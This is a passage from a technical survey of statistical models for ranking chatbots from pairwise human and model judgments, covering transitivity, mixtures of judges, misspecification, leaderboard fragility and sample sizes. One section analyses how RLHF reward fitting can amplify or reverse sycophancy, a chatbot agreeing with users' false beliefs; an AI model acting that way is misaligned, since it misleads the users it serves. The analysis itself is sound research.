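An analyst could start with the rankings that Kirk and colleagues released. The two fine-tuned chatbots came from the same base model and the same preference data, so the noise in people's judgments of them may well be correlated. With the published weights, Plackett-Luce predicts that the two will finish next to each other in 54% of rankings. A clearly higher share would be evidence that people treat them as near-duplicates.

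## Whether judges share one common order

The simple forms of the Plackett-Luce, Thurstone and Mallows models treat disagreement between judges as noise around one set of scores or one central order. Critics object that people want different things from a chatbot, such as brevity or thoroughness, so their pooled votes may not fit any single set of scores or order. Even when the votes do fit one, it can hide what a large minority prefers.

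*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six chatbots, a to f. In a split population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. In a mixed population, tastes vary more, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c, and everyone ranks f fourth. In both populations, the chatbot that comes earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes in every pair, so a model fitted to pairwise votes gives the same leaderboard for both. If users try only the top three, everyone in the mixed population will find their favourite, but 40% of the split population will find only the three chatbots they like least.

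Mallows-RMJ with φ = 2/3 predicts all of these pairwise shares exactly, so a perfect fit to pairwise votes is no evidence that users share an order.

### Stochastic transitivity

Pooled votes can still rule out a single order if the shares for different pairs are inconsistent. Suppose at least half of votes favour A over B, and at least half favour B over C. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that at least half favour A over C. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires A's share against C to be at least the smaller of the other two shares, and the strong version requires it to be at least the larger.

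| Model | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thurstonian, Case V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thurstonian, unequal or correlated noise | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Mallows, Kendall distance or RMJ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture of several types of judge | Not always | Not always | Not always |

Correlated noise can break strong transitivity even when all judges share one set of scores. Suppose A is a slightly improved copy of B, and their noise terms have a correlation of 0.995. Then A can beat B in 80% of votes and B can beat an unrelated response, C, in 55%, while A beats C in only 57%.

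In a mixture, each judge belongs to one of several types, and each type has its own scores or central order. A mixture can break even weak transitivity. In the earlier example of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each judge is consistent, but two-to-one majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Mixtures do have to obey one rule. If every judge's choices come from rankings, then

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1.

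For up to five items, pairwise vote shares can come from a mixture of rankings if and only if every triple satisfies this inequality, according to *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025). Pooling judges who are each consistent therefore can't produce a three-way cycle in which every winner takes more than two-thirds of the votes. The inequality neither implies weak transitivity nor follows from it. For example, if A beats B with 90% of the votes, B beats C with 90% and A beats C with 60%, the shares satisfy weak transitivity but break the inequality.

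In the running example, A beats B two times in three, and B beats C equally often. The inequality then requires only that A win at least a third of its votes against C. The single-order models in their basic forms predicted a share between 66.7% and 80.6%, but a mixture of judges can produce any share from 33.3% to 100%.

### A misfit without a cycle

Pooled votes can also fail to fit a score model even when they pass every test of transitivity. Suppose half of the judges follow a Bradley-Terry model with log-odds of 3 for A over B and for B over C, and therefore 6 for A over C. The other half are indifferent and pick at random.

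| Comparison | Judges with a preference | Indifferent judges | Pool | Bradley-Terry fitted to neighbours | Bradley-Terry fitted to all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, and B over C | 95.3% | 50.0% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 67.0% |
| A over C | 99.8% | 50.0% | 74.9% | 87.6% | 80.5% |

No Bradley-Terry model fits the pooled judgments, even though no individual judge is irrational. Fitting the model to all three pairs leaves every prediction about 5.6 points off. Half of the judges almost never err and the rest always guess, so the pooled share barely rises with the gap in quality. An analyst might wrongly conclude from this that people have a fixed error rate, as in Mallows-RMJ. A similar mixture of judges could contribute to the misfit that Makur and Singh found among 21 Arena systems, although position bias could also explain it.

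### Cycles in people's votes

Some triples of chatbots form cycles in human votes. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists violations of weak, moderate and strong transitivity in an early set of 33,000 Arena conversations. For example, the small chatbots RWKV-4-Raven-14B, chatglm-6b and gpt4all-13b-snoozy violate weak transitivity. The data still have a Condorcet winner, a chatbot that beats each of the others in a majority of votes.

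These examples lack a comparison with chance, and chance alone produces many violations. If three systems are equally good and each pair has many votes, the observed shares will form a cycle a quarter of the time. They will violate moderate transitivity half the time and strong transitivity three-quarters of the time. These rates fall slowly as the differences in quality grow. If the true shares are 55%, 55% and 60% and each pair has 51 votes, about one triple in ten will still show a cycle. Since 20 systems form 1,140 triples, an analyst who looks for cycles among closely matched systems will almost certainly find some.

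In a larger study of Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that allowing for cycles did little to improve predictions. They compared each pair's direct results with the log-odds implied by results against shared opponents, using separate votes for the two. For unrelated systems, the direct log-odds rose by 0.99 for each unit of the indirect log-odds, where a score model predicts exactly 1. They also fitted a model that allows cycles, with four parameters per system. It reduced log loss on held-out votes by at most 0.0002, from about 1.05, and did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs that were not in its training data.

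In the 2024 data, the squared deviations from the predictions were 1.71 times as large as chance alone would produce. With about 430 votes per pair, this means a typical extra error of about two percentage points. Related systems, changing voters and differences between prompts could all contribute. Because this error is small, strong, stable cycles among Arena systems seem rare, though voters can disagree without producing such cycles, as in the split population.

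### Cycles in language models' judgments

Results on language-model judges are more plentiful because researchers can ask a model to judge every pair repeatedly. They say nothing directly about people.

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked three models to judge long answers to questions. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of testable triples, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. A triple was testable only if the first two verdicts formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C. On such triples, a judge that tossed coins would complete a cycle half the time. These rates are not comparable with those in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), which divides the number of cycles by the number of all triples, so the coin-tossing judge would score 25%.

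More capable models seem to be more consistent. Across 20 models choosing between Quora answers, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. Some of the cycles come from position bias, and the correlation weakens to −0.60 when the most biased models are excluded. When Song and colleagues had ten Llama models choose between gambles, only 11 of 600 tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity.

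Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) make the most careful comparison with chance in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They repeatedly asked seven language models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. For each triple, they measured how far the best item's share of votes against the worst fell below the minimum required by strong transitivity. They then simulated votes from a single order, with a link function fitted to the data, to estimate the average shortfall expected by chance. The observed shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases, even when they held the prompt wording and the order of the options fixed.

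Chawla and colleagues suggest this happens because each model mixes several orders, but they acknowledge that correlated noise could produce the same votes. An extra order can also come from confusion about a fact rather than from different values. For example, Denver, the 19th largest American city, came third in two of the orders they inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 41st in the main one.

### Separating disagreement from error

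A 50–50 vote could come from judges who are all unsure, from two firm camps of equal size, or from judges who consider the responses equal but have to pick one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no number of anonymous two-way votes can distinguish these cases. This matters to developers because they can average out random error, but two camps may need different answers, and judges who see no difference may need a clearer question.

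Saravanan and colleagues show that asking the same judges twice reveals the stable part. Count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and let τ be the variance of judges' personal averages. If a judge's two answers are independent apart from the judge's own preference, then

chance that two judges disagree − chance that one judge disagrees with themselves = τ/2.

In the earlier example with indifferent judges, two randomly chosen judges disagree about A and B 39.8% of the time, while a judge asked twice gives different answers 29.5% of the time, a gap of 10.2 points. If every judge instead had the preferences of the decisive half but clicked at random half the time, all the pairwise shares would stay the same, but the gap would fall to zero because the judges would no longer differ. Allowing judges to abstain or declare a tie shows how often they have no preference.

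Saravanan and colleagues tested these methods only on synthetic data. PRISM-X allows a rough estimate for people, because its participants both ranked and rated four chatbots. Participants' own rankings and ratings disagreed on about one pair in five, while the published Plackett-Luce odds imply that two different participants would disagree on about 48% of pairs. On these figures, more than half of the disagreement between people was stable. This probably overstates differences in taste, because each participant judged their own conversations, some of which went better than others. Participants may also have remembered their first answers.

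### Recovering the types of judge

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that anonymous pairwise votes are not enough to identify the types of judge, even when an analyst knows that judges differ, but that rankings of three or more responses can be enough.

Suppose half of the judges rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone ranked at random. Rankings distinguish the two cases because they record several judgments from the same person: B always comes second in the first case but only a third of the time in the second. Pairwise votes would also separate the two camps if each judge voted on all three pairs and the votes were linked to the judge's identity. A site that discards the identity loses this information.

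An analyst can identify the types from rankings only by also assuming something about how each type chooses. If all six orders of three responses are equally common, there may be one type that ranks at random or six equally common types that each always report a different order. Likewise, with only one ranking from each judge, the analyst cannot distinguish judges who are always indifferent from judges who sometimes rank carelessly, if the careless rankings are completely random. Analysts usually solve this by assuming that each type follows a Plackett-Luce or Mallows model and that there are few types relative to the number of items ranked.

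In Thurstonian models, correlated noise can represent tastes that some judges share, but pairwise votes cannot determine the correlations. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proposes asking people to pick the best of three responses instead. Even then, the scale's zero point and unit remain arbitrary.

Strong assumptions can sometimes make up for missing links between votes. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of Bradley-Terry models to pairwise choices among 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs. They recovered up to four types well in simulations, but they generated the data from the same kind of mixture that they fitted, which real judges may not follow.

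### Models with more than one order

A mixture of Plackett-Luce or Mallows models gives each type its own parameters and averages the types' predictions:

P(ranking) = sum over types of (share of judges in the type × P(ranking under that type's model)).

Analysts often fit mixtures by expectation maximization. Starting from a guess, the method computes the probability that each judge belongs to each type, given that judge's rankings. It then refits each type's model, weighting each judge by that probability, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The result can depend on the starting guess. Adding types always improves the fit to the training data, so analysts need held-out judges to choose the number of types.

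Chawla and colleagues also applied their mixture to people's answers in the Moral Machine experiment, which asks whom a runaway car should spare. These are not judgments of AI outputs. A single order would have hidden the differences between the mixture's three components. The largest, with a weight of 59%, favoured children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favoured lawful, high-status people such as doctors and executives. The third had a weight of 15%.

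When the analyst knows the judges' demographics, a hierarchical model can give each demographic group its own scores and pull them towards the overall scores when the group has few votes. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow used such a model, with Davidson's treatment of ties, to analyse judgments of 28 chatbots by 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. They found that age was the main source of disagreement between groups and that a chatbot's rank could shift substantially from one age group to another.

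They then weighted the groups to match the census. Suppose people under 35 cast 60% of votes but make up 30% of the population, and that they choose a chatbot 70% of the time while everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. The chatbot wins 58% of the raw votes but only 49% after weighting, so it loses its majority. People in the same group may still want different things, however, and weighting cannot correct for that.

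Other models don't assume an order, so they can represent cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each response a short vector instead of a single score. With two coordinates (x, y) per response, the log-odds that response 1 beats response 2 are x₁y₂ − x₂y₁. Three responses spaced evenly around a circle of radius 0.89 then form a cycle in which each beats the next two times in three. The paper tests the model on triples constructed so that A beats B on one criterion, such as honesty, B beats C on another, and C beats A on the first criterion again. The test shows that the model can learn a cycle, but not that people's overall judgments contain any.

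Pairwise votes can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits preferences into a part that fits a single scale and a cyclic part. Suppose A beats B and B beats C two times in three, but A beats C only 60% of the time. The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A are 0.693, 0.693 and −0.405, which add up to 0.981 instead of zero. The cyclic part is a third of this, 0.327 per pair. Removing it leaves gaps of 0.366 between neighbours and 0.732 between A and C, which add up as a score model requires. The order is still A, B, C, but almost half of the log-odds between neighbours is cyclic.

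When preferences do form cycles, no single response is best. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes one remedy, Nash learning, which looks for a chatbot whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other chatbot. In the two-to-one cycle, the solution is to give each of the three responses a third of the time.

### When a single score is still useful

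Defenders of a single score can accept that judges differ and still argue that one is needed, because a developer often has to release one chatbot for everyone and a leaderboard has to list one first. In Petrova and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best chatbot overall, despite differences between age groups. When one chatbot is this likely to be the best, a single ranking gives most readers what they need.

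Xiao, Shi and colleagues defend reward models more formally in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025). Suppose 51% of people prefer C to A, 51% prefer C to B, and 90% prefer A to B. C is the Condorcet winner, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair ranks A first, because A wins more votes in total. Xiao and colleagues prove that if each pair has only one label, as in most training data, a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score. If pairs have several labels, developers can get the same guarantee by replacing them with the majority label. But the response that wins all its labelled comparisons may not be the population's Condorcet winner, because a single label on a pair that splits 51 to 49 favours the minority's choice almost half the time.

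Pooled votes may also not be enough to find the best single chatbot for a varied population. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that the right target is the average reward across types of user, and that finding it requires some information about the annotators, though even a little helps.

Haghtalab and colleagues keep a single leaderboard but change how it treats minorities. They ask that no more than about 1/k of users prefer any one chatbot outside the top k to every chatbot in it. In the split population, 40% of users prefer f to each of a, b and c, which exceeds the limit of a third, so f should move into the top three. On partly simulated data based on Arena votes, the Bradley-Terry ranking sometimes broke this rule, while their method came much closer to satisfying it. The method needs several votes from each user, and its proven guarantee is weak because it only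 limits the share of such users to roughly 16/k, which has no effect unless k exceeds 16.

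## What each model estimates when its assumptions are false

When judges want different things, a model may be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces their votes. Maximum likelihood still returns scores or a central order, and the estimate still becomes more stable with more votes. The result it converges to depends on the model, and often on which pairs people compared.

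### The closest fit

As votes accumulate, a model fitted by maximum likelihood approaches the member of its family with the lowest expected log loss. No model can remove the part of that loss that comes from randomness in the votes, so the fit minimises the rest, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones, averaged over pairs and weighted by each pair's share of the votes. The weights don't matter if the model is true, because it can then fit every pair perfectly. A false model has to fit some pairs worse in order to fit others better, and the weights affect which pairs it fits more closely.

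For the Bradley-Terry model, the best fit has a simple description. Suppose people cast n votes on items i and j, item i wins a share p of them, and the model predicts σ(d), where d is i's score minus j's. Raising i's score slightly changes the log-likelihood of these votes at the rate n × (p − σ(d)), which is i's observed wins minus its predicted wins. At the maximum, these rates add up to zero over all of i's opponents, so

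total observed wins of i = total predicted wins of i.

This holds for every item, even when the model is false. It constrains only the totals, so the model can overestimate how often i beats one opponent if it underestimates how often i beats another.

Now suppose every pair has the same number of votes. If A's fitted score is higher than B's, the model predicts that A beats B more than half the time and does better than B against every other output. A therefore has more predicted wins than B, and so more observed wins. The fitted order is the order of total wins, which voting theorists call the Borda order. Xiao and colleagues credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing this for reward models.

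### How the choice of pairs changes the winner

Suppose there is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. If every pair gets the same number of votes, all three have the same number of wins, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them equal scores. The next table shows what happens when people compare one pair ten times as often as the others.

| Votes on A and B | Votes on B and C | Votes on C and A | Fitted order |
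|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | Three-way tie |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | A, C, B |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | B, A, C |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | C, B, A |

Any of the three can rank first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. In the second row, the model predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, but A wins a third of the votes between them. Multiplying all the vote counts by a thousand would only make the analyst more confident in the order.

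Leaderboards sample pairs unevenly. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, list several reasons, such as resolving close contests, assessing new systems quickly and keeping users happy by showing them good chatbots. Their target is the Bradley-Terry scores that fit best when every pair counts equally. To estimate these scores, they divide each vote's weight by the probability that the platform chose that pair. In the second row of the table, this gives each vote involving C ten times the weight of a vote on A against B, which restores the tie. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* weights Arena votes in a similar way.

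The correction works only if every pair has some chance of appearing, and it magnifies the noise in pairs that rarely appear. Weighting all pairs equally is also a choice, and it makes the target depend on which systems are on the list. For example, a developer can raise a system's average win rate by entering many slightly weaker versions of it.

### Borda and Kemeny orders

Suppose five people rank three responses from best to worst. Three rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so A is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by five votes to none.

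| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

The Borda order is B, A, C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes predicts that people prefer B to A 58% of the time, although 60% prefer A. Plackett-Luce fitted to the five full rankings also puts B first, with weights of 0.32 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.15 for C. Its best fit matches the number of times each response is chosen from those remaining, so its order can differ from the Borda order on other data.

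A Mallows model with Kendall distance, fitted to full rankings, gives the Kemeny order, which has the smallest total distance to the rankings. The order A, B, C has a total distance of 4, and B, A, C has 5. The other four orders have larger totals, so A is first in the fitted order.

A Condorcet winner is always first in the Kemeny order. If it were lower, moving it to the top would reverse only its comparisons with the items above it, and a majority agrees with each of those reversals. The total distance would fall, so the original order could not have been the best. The same argument applies to Mallows-RMJ fitted to pairwise votes, where the best order contradicts the fewest votes. Uneven sampling therefore cannot displace a Condorcet winner, provided every pair has enough votes to show which item the majority prefers. The order of items in a cycle, however, still depends on the number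 of votes per pair.

If C drops out, the Bradley-Terry model ranks A first instead of B, because A beats B by three votes to two. The Kemeny order puts A first with or without C. But Kemeny isn't better for every purpose. A developer who wants to avoid disappointing people might well prefer B, because two of the five people rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

Thurstone's Case V estimates an order close to the Borda order. Its best fit also balances observed against predicted wins, but it gives more weight to errors on lopsided pairs. An error on a pair with a predicted share of 95% counts about 1.36 times as much as an equal error on an even pair. This weighting can change the winner. Suppose A beats B in 52% of votes and beats C in 93%, while B beats C in 96.5%. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, Bradley-Terry puts A first and Case V puts B first. They disagree here only because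 A and B are nearly tied, so choosing between logistic and normal noise should matter much less than choosing between either of them and Mallows.

Some errors come from the votes themselves, because a vote records which option won but not by how much. *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot policies, gives an example in which one policy scores 1 on 70% of trials and 0 on the rest, while another always scores 0.85. The first has a lower average but wins 70% of their comparisons, so Bradley-Terry ranks it higher however much data there is. If these were the only two policies, the Kemeny order would also rank the first one higher.

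### When the reward points the other way

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an example where misspecification reverses the direction of a reward. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. In the example, responses a and b endorse a user's false belief, while c and d correct it. The chatbot writes response a 10% of the time, b 50%, c 30% and d 10%, and the training comparisons follow these frequencies. The last column below applies the logistic function to the responses' fitted rewards.

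| Comparison | True share preferring the agreeing response | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a against c | 41.4% | 39.7% |
| a against d | 12.6% | 50.2% |
| b against c | 35.6% | 47.0% |
| b against d | 98.0% | 57.6% |

Shapira and colleagues measure bias as the average log-odds in favour of agreement, weighted by how often the chatbot writes each response. Here it is +0.316, which suggests that people favour agreement. But the fitted reward averages 0.066 lower for agreeing responses than for corrections, so light training on this reward would make the chatbot agree less.

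Agreeing responses win only 48.4% of the comparisons with corrections. The average log-odds are still positive because b wins a very large share of its comparisons with d, and log-odds give extreme shares a large weight. Bradley-Terry has to match the number of wins, so its estimate reflects the 48.4% rather than the average log-odds.

Here too, the estimated rewards depend on how often people compare each pair. If people compared every pair equally often, the same preferences would give agreeing responses an average reward about 0.30 higher, with the average still weighted by how often the chatbot writes each response. Response d would move from last place to second. A developer could therefore reverse the direction of training by changing which responses people compare.

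Shapira and colleagues also prove that the sign can't reverse if the model's average error is small enough and no probability is too extreme. If all the true and fitted probabilities for these comparisons lie between 10% and 90%, the fitted gap in reward falls below the average log-odds by at most the model's average error divided by 0.09. An average error of one percentage point can then lower the gap by at most 0.11, which is too little to reverse a bias of 0.316. The example doesn't meet these conditions, because its average error is about 17 points and one share is 98%. It proves that a reversal is possible but doesn't show how common reversals are.

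### Removing and corrupting votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top system on a leaderboard. Trying every set would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two systems, removed the most influential votes and refitted the model to check the result. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to reversed and added votes. The table shows how many changes each study needed.

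| Data | Votes | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Both searches are approximate, so a smaller set may exist. The lower of the two removal counts is the better estimate of the minimum. MT-bench is more robust, probably because it has only six systems, carefully designed questions and expert judges.

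On Chatbot Arena, the two votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence on Bradley-Terry scores. A loss with a predicted probability of 5% pulls the loser's score down by 0.95 of a win, compared with 0.5 for a loss between equally rated chatbots.

These flips reflect small changes in score, and they were possible only because the two systems were almost tied. Suppose a system has 3,000 votes, and p(1 − p) averages 0.2 across them. Removing two such upsets would raise its score by about 0.003 and change its predicted share against an equal opponent by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The Kemeny order can also flip after a few removals if the deciding majorities are narrow, so this fragility is no reason to prefer a Mallows model.

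Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that 30 random changes barely affected the overall order. When they also required the lower-ranked system's confidence interval to end up entirely above its rival's, it took about 13 times as many targeted changes on average. Intervals are a better summary than ranks when systems are close. In an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard, Sargent and colleagues found that the top system's plausible ranks ran from 1 to 29.

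Deliberate manipulation is a more serious problem. Huang and colleagues report that in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), adding a few hundred votes to about 1.7 million changed the top rankings. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that leaderboards designed in good faith are still vulnerable if they rely on Bradley-Terry. Switching to another ranking model would not remove the danger, since fake votes can also create a false majority.

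Removing a whole system is a better test of the model's assumptions. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, dropping one system would make the other scores less precise but would not change what they estimate. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that removing influential systems could reorder much of the list. Some of that reordering may be noise, but the five-person example shows how misspecification can have the same effect.

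### Near-certain preferences

Suppose A beats C 99% of the time, B beats C 98% of the time and nobody has compared A with B. Bradley-Terry predicts that A beats B 67% of the time. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) points out that such predictions are unstable. In the table, only A's win rate against C changes.

| A beats C | Bradley-Terry, A beats B | Thurstone's Case V, A beats B |
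|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| 99% | 66.9% | 60.7% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95.2% |

The first and last rows differ by about two upsets in 100 votes. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the problem affects any model with a smooth, symmetric link function that rises from 0 to 1. Case V is slightly less sensitive because the normal curve converts extreme shares into smaller gaps. Mallows-RMJ avoids the swing because it treats 98% and 99.99% the same, but this also means it can't rank A against B from these votes.

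They also prove that Plackett-Luce is less sensitive for rankings of three or more items than for pairs. The two results are not quite comparable, because for longer lists they study the probability of a whole ranking. Plackett-Luce's predicted probability that A beats B depends on the other odds exactly as Bradley-Terry's does. Longer rankings help mainly because they let people compare A and B directly, which leaves less to infer.

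To see whether trained chatbots behave the same way, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the examples comparing them, the second beat the third in anywhere from 0 to 100%, and no example compared the first with the third. The chatbot's learned preferences sometimes jumped from near 0 to near 1 after a fairly small change in the data. Not all the jumps came where the theory predicted, so some may be due to the chatbot's existing biases or to difficulties in training.

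### Methods without a link function

An analyst who distrusts the logistic curve can rank systems by Borda score, which is a system's average chance of beating each of the others. It is the simplest measure that keeps its meaning even if no score model is true. If every pair has votes, the analyst can estimate it by averaging the system's observed win shares against each opponent. This gives the same order as a Bradley-Terry fit to balanced votes, so the benefit is in how the scores can be interpreted.

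*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared Bradley-Terry rankings with rankings by raw win rate. The rank correlation between the two was 0.98 on a dataset of 11 systems with 501 to 529 comparisons each, and 0.91 on Arena data for 57 systems with 954 to 30,416 comparisons each. Much of the disagreement on the Arena data may come from the win rates, because a system's raw win rate is higher when it faces weaker opponents. A Borda score avoids this by giving each opponent equal weight.

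Frauen and colleagues offer a more general nonparametric method. It can use any machine-learning model to estimate how the preference probabilities vary with the prompt, and then converts them into scores by a rule the analyst chooses. The rule can be the Borda score, a projection of the log-odds onto a single scale, or Rank Centrality, which resembles Google's PageRank. In their version of Rank Centrality, an imaginary rater moves repeatedly from one system to another, choosing the next system in proportion to how often it beats the current one. The more time the rater spends at a system, the higher its score. Whichever rule is used, a correction step reduces how much errors in the estimated probabilities affect the scores.

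A method that avoids a link function still requires a choice of target. In the five-person example, Borda scores put B first, but this version of Rank Centrality puts A first, with scores of 0.43 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.22 for C. The log-odds projection gives no answer because B always beats C, which makes their log-odds infinite. Frauen and colleagues must also assume that every pair has some chance of being compared and that, for a given prompt, the choice of pair is unrelated to the preference.

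The method that learns the link function from the data has a similar problem, because two items can have different latent scores but identical predictions where the learned curve is flat. Yamasaki therefore recommends ranking items by the Borda scores implied by the fitted probabilities.

### A right order with wrong probabilities

Careless voting can distort the probabilities without changing the order. If 10% of votes on every pair are random, each true share moves a tenth of the way towards 50%, so 80% becomes 77%. With balanced comparisons, the expected Borda order and the Kemeny order stay the same. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two systems by up to five ranks. Chance or uneven sampling could produce such shifts, especially among closely matched systems.

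Misspecification can do the same, as with the odds between related chatbots, which Bakshi and colleagues corrected without much change to the leaderboard.

A developer can also give up accurate probabilities on purpose. Xiao and colleagues propose labeling each pair that has several votes with the majority's choice. Bradley-Terry fitted to these labels ranks responses by the number of opponents they beat, which is known as the Copeland order. In the five-person example, this puts A first, in agreement with Kemeny. But in the majority labels A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, so the fit keeps improving as the gaps between scores grow, and no finite scores are best. The model recovers the majority's order but no longer reflects that A's majorities were only three to two.

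Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response will win its comparison, without showing it the opponent. The classifier's output estimates the response's chance of beating a typical opponent, so when comparisons are balanced, ranking responses by this output estimates the Borda order too. An order is enough for choosing the best of several responses, but not for reinforcement learning.

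## How many judgments each model needs

The number of judgments an analyst needs depends on the goal as well as the model. Estimating latent scores, predicting new votes and recovering the right order can take very different amounts of data.

### Scores, predictions and order

Suppose people compare 20 equally good chatbots and cast 100 votes on every pair, or 19,000 in all. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, the standard error of the gap between two scores is about √(8/(nk)), where n is the number of chatbots and k is the number of votes per pair. Here it is 0.063, or about 1.6 percentage points in the predicted share of votes that one chatbot wins against the other. Estimating that share from the pair's 100 direct votes alone would give a standard error of 5 points. The extra precision comes from both chatbots' results against the other 18.

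The same rate holds when the chatbots differ in quality. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proves that under both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's Case V, the typical error in a score shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), and that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. The constant grows with the range of the scores, because lopsided splits reveal little about the size of the gap between two chatbots. Under Bradley-Terry, a vote on a pair that splits 95 to 5 carries about a fifth as much information as a vote on an evenly matched pair.

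Makur and Singh prove that the fitted scores converge at the same rate even when the model is false, if we measure the error from the best-fitting scores instead of the true ones. If the best-fitting scores mispredict a typical pair by 2 points, the 19,000 votes in the example are enough to make sampling error smaller than misspecification error.

Good predictions take the fewest votes. With N votes in total, the expected log loss on new votes from the same pairs exceeds the best possible by about (n − 1)/(2N), which is 0.0005 in the example. Recovering the order can take far more votes. If one of the 20 chatbots would beat another 60% of the time, about 3,600 votes spread over all the pairs give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between them. If it would win only 51% of the time, the same chance requires about 370,000 votes.

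Reward models can't rely on repeated votes, because most responses appear in only one comparison. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. The error is then proportional to √(d/N), regardless of the number of responses. Fixing the features is a simplification, since developers usually train them too.

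Even when the weights converge in this sense, the response with the highest fitted reward can be a poor choice, because a response that rarely appears in the data can get a high score by chance. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which this choice falls short of the best reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. Choosing by a cautious lower estimate of the reward instead makes the shortfall shrink in proportion to 1/√N.

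### Which pairs people compare

The next table shows four ways to spread the same 19,000 votes over 20 equally good chatbots. The errors are standard errors of the difference between two scores under Bradley-Terry.

| Pairs compared | Votes per pair | Typical error, compared pairs | Largest error, any pair | Votes needed to match the first design on its largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 100 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 19,000 |
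| Each chatbot against one reference | 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.089 | 38,000 |
| All pairs within two groups of ten, plus one pair linking them | 209 | 0.063 | 0.164 | 127,000 |
| A chain, with each chatbot against the next | 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.276 | 361,000 |

In the chain, the gap between the first and last chatbots is the sum of 19 smaller gaps, so their errors accumulate. But the typical error on the compared pairs is the same in every design. Shah and colleagues prove more generally that the rate for predicting votes on the compared pairs does not depend on the design. The design matters when the analyst wants accurate scores, or accurate predictions for pairs that people seldom compare.

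For n items and N votes, Shah and colleagues show that the total squared error in the scores scales as n²/N when people compare every pair or each item with one reference. For a chain, they show only that the error lies between n³/N and n⁴/N. In their simulations of Thurstonian votes, the chain and the two linked groups had the largest errors.

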